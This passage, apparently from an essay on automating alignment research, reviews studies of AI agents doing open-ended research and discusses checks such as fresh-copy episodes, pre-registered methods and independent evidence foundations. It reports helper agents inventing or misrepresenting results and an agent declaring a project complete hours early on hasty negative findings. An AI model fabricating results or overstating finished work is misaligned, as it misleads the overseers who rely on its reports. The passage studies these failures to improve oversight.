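Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research*, tested agents on work that no benchmark could score. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent, also running on Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, a budget of $3,000 for its own use of the model, and further credits for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

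The authors rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, and their early ideas resembled the authors' own. But the agents discarded those ideas after small, weak tests and then built on the negative results.

One agent was looking for a way to detect when the input to a certain kind of model no longer resembles its training data. The agent considered six approaches and rejected them all within 14 hours. It had more than 100 hours left but never returned to them, and it wrote a paper arguing that the kind of signal it had looked for did not exist. One of the original authors called this conclusion "a huge leap". The agent had based the whole project on a hasty early conclusion.

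AI reviewers also criticized the agents' work over many rounds and raised many of the objections that the human experts later made. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of starting again. So reviewers can find an error without getting it corrected. Kirgis and colleagues say they can't tell how good the AI reviewers were, because both papers were bad and the reviewers might have rejected good ones too.

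Other checks worked better. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a helper agent invented or misrepresented results. The coordinating agent, which had instructions to double-check the helpers' work, caught all five.

The study is small. Its reviewers had already answered the research questions their own way, and they knew that an AI had written the papers. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team were known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. When they repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same problems appeared. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (Trehan and Chopra, 2026) reports similar difficulties in four attempts at automated research, three of which failed. One recurring problem was a bias toward the defaults in the training data.

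None of these studies tested a pure imitator. A good imitation of an able researcher would give up on a failing project about as often as she does, so it may not share the agents' stubbornness, but it might stop work too early, as they did. The agents spent less than half of their model budget, and one declared its project complete seven hours early. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that the agents misjudged what they could do in a few hours because they learned from people, who can't rewrite a paper hundreds of times in an afternoon. An imitator of Bob would have Bob's sense of how long things take, which is wrong for a system that works much faster.

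The studies also can't measure how often everyone misses an error, because benchmarks and expert reviewers reveal only the errors they catch. The argument of Bowkis and colleagues depends on that frequency.

### Human research communities share errors too

Human researchers read the same books, use the same methods and follow the same fashions, yet they have corrected many of their mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed in the luminiferous aether, a substance that was supposed to carry light waves. Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity of 1905 led physicists to abandon it. Perhaps a community of imitated researchers could correct its mistakes too.

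Bowkis and colleagues use the same example and accept that science generally corrects itself. They argue that it does so through repeated testing, which works well in physics and less well in fields such as psychology, where hypotheses are harder to verify. Imitated physicists could presumably run Michelson and Morley's experiment too, so the reply is good wherever a decisive experiment is possible.

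It is also weaker in two other ways. Believing in the aether for another 18 years did little harm, but a wrong safety assessment may cause harm before anyone corrects it. And correction often starts with someone who disagrees with almost everyone else. An imitator trained on the physics papers of the 1890s would give Einstein's ideas a very low probability, and if copies of it settled questions by majority vote, those ideas would appear even less often. A community of imitators would need a way to protect rare dissent, perhaps by imitating the dissenters separately and letting each demand a new test.

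### Research that experiments can check

Carlsmith is more hopeful than Bowkis and colleagues because he thinks much alignment research is like ordinary science. He distinguishes three kinds of work by how people evaluate it. Some work aims to improve a number, such as a benchmark score. Empirical science needs more judgment, but experiments can test its claims, and people have a fairly strong record of evaluating it. People can evaluate conceptual research, which includes philosophy and the design of overall safety strategies, only by thinking and arguing, and their record is much weaker. Carlsmith quotes Yudkowsky's remark that people had spent ten years unable to decide whether Yudkowsky or Christiano was right about alignment.

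Carlsmith proposes automating empirical research first. The automated researchers could then run many experiments on the tools people need to evaluate the rest of the research, such as methods for inspecting an AI's internal workings or for using AI to help human judges. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that experiments can't test.

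This is the strongest of the replies, and the results of Chen and colleagues support its first step. An experiment can correct an imitator's error even if every copy shares it, because the result doesn't depend on what the copies believe. But the plan still ends with a judgment about what all the experiments mean together. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, is partly conceptual for this reason. Bowkis and colleagues' argument applies most strongly to that final judgment. Carlsmith's plan reduces the amount of work that nobody can check, but some of it remains just before the irreversible decision.

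### Short episodes with outside checks

Developers could also divide a year-long task into short episodes, start each with a fresh copy of the imitator, and have something outside the imitator check each result before the next copy uses it.

Chen and colleagues did much of this. Each attempt began in a fresh session, with a file of earlier attempts and scores instead of a growing conversation. Before training a model, the agent had to describe its method in a short paper that it couldn't change after seeing the result. Another model compared the paper with the code, and a separate program scored the outcome. This arrangement limits the cascades of errors that occur when a model sees its own mistakes and prevents an agent from inventing a justification afterwards.

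Starting again with fresh copies can't remove errors that the checks don't measure, and the copies still have to pass on information. In a small test on sycophancy, the agents did worse when they couldn't read each other's results, so sharing results spreads useful knowledge as well as errors. If earlier copies recorded the claim that a set of questions measures honesty, every fresh copy will start from it.

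Bowkis and colleagues suggest shortening the record by having an agent periodically design a few new studies that capture the findings of a large body of research. People could then check these studies more closely. They propose scoring the studies by how well another agent can use them to predict the conclusions of the original research. If the original conclusions share a mistake, though, a set of studies that reproduces the mistake will get a high score.

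Outside checks are most valuable when they test assumptions that many findings share. In the honesty example, a person who spends a month investigating whether the questions measure honesty protects all 200 experiments, instead of the few they could recheck in that time. Adding an independent foundation also helps more than adding findings to an existing one. If each foundation supports at most 3 to 1 odds in favor of safety, a thousand findings on one foundation still give at most 3 to 1, but findings on five independent foundations can give up to 243 to 1. Imitated researchers could look for such foundations themselves, but if they share a blind spot, someone else has to confirm that the foundations are independent.
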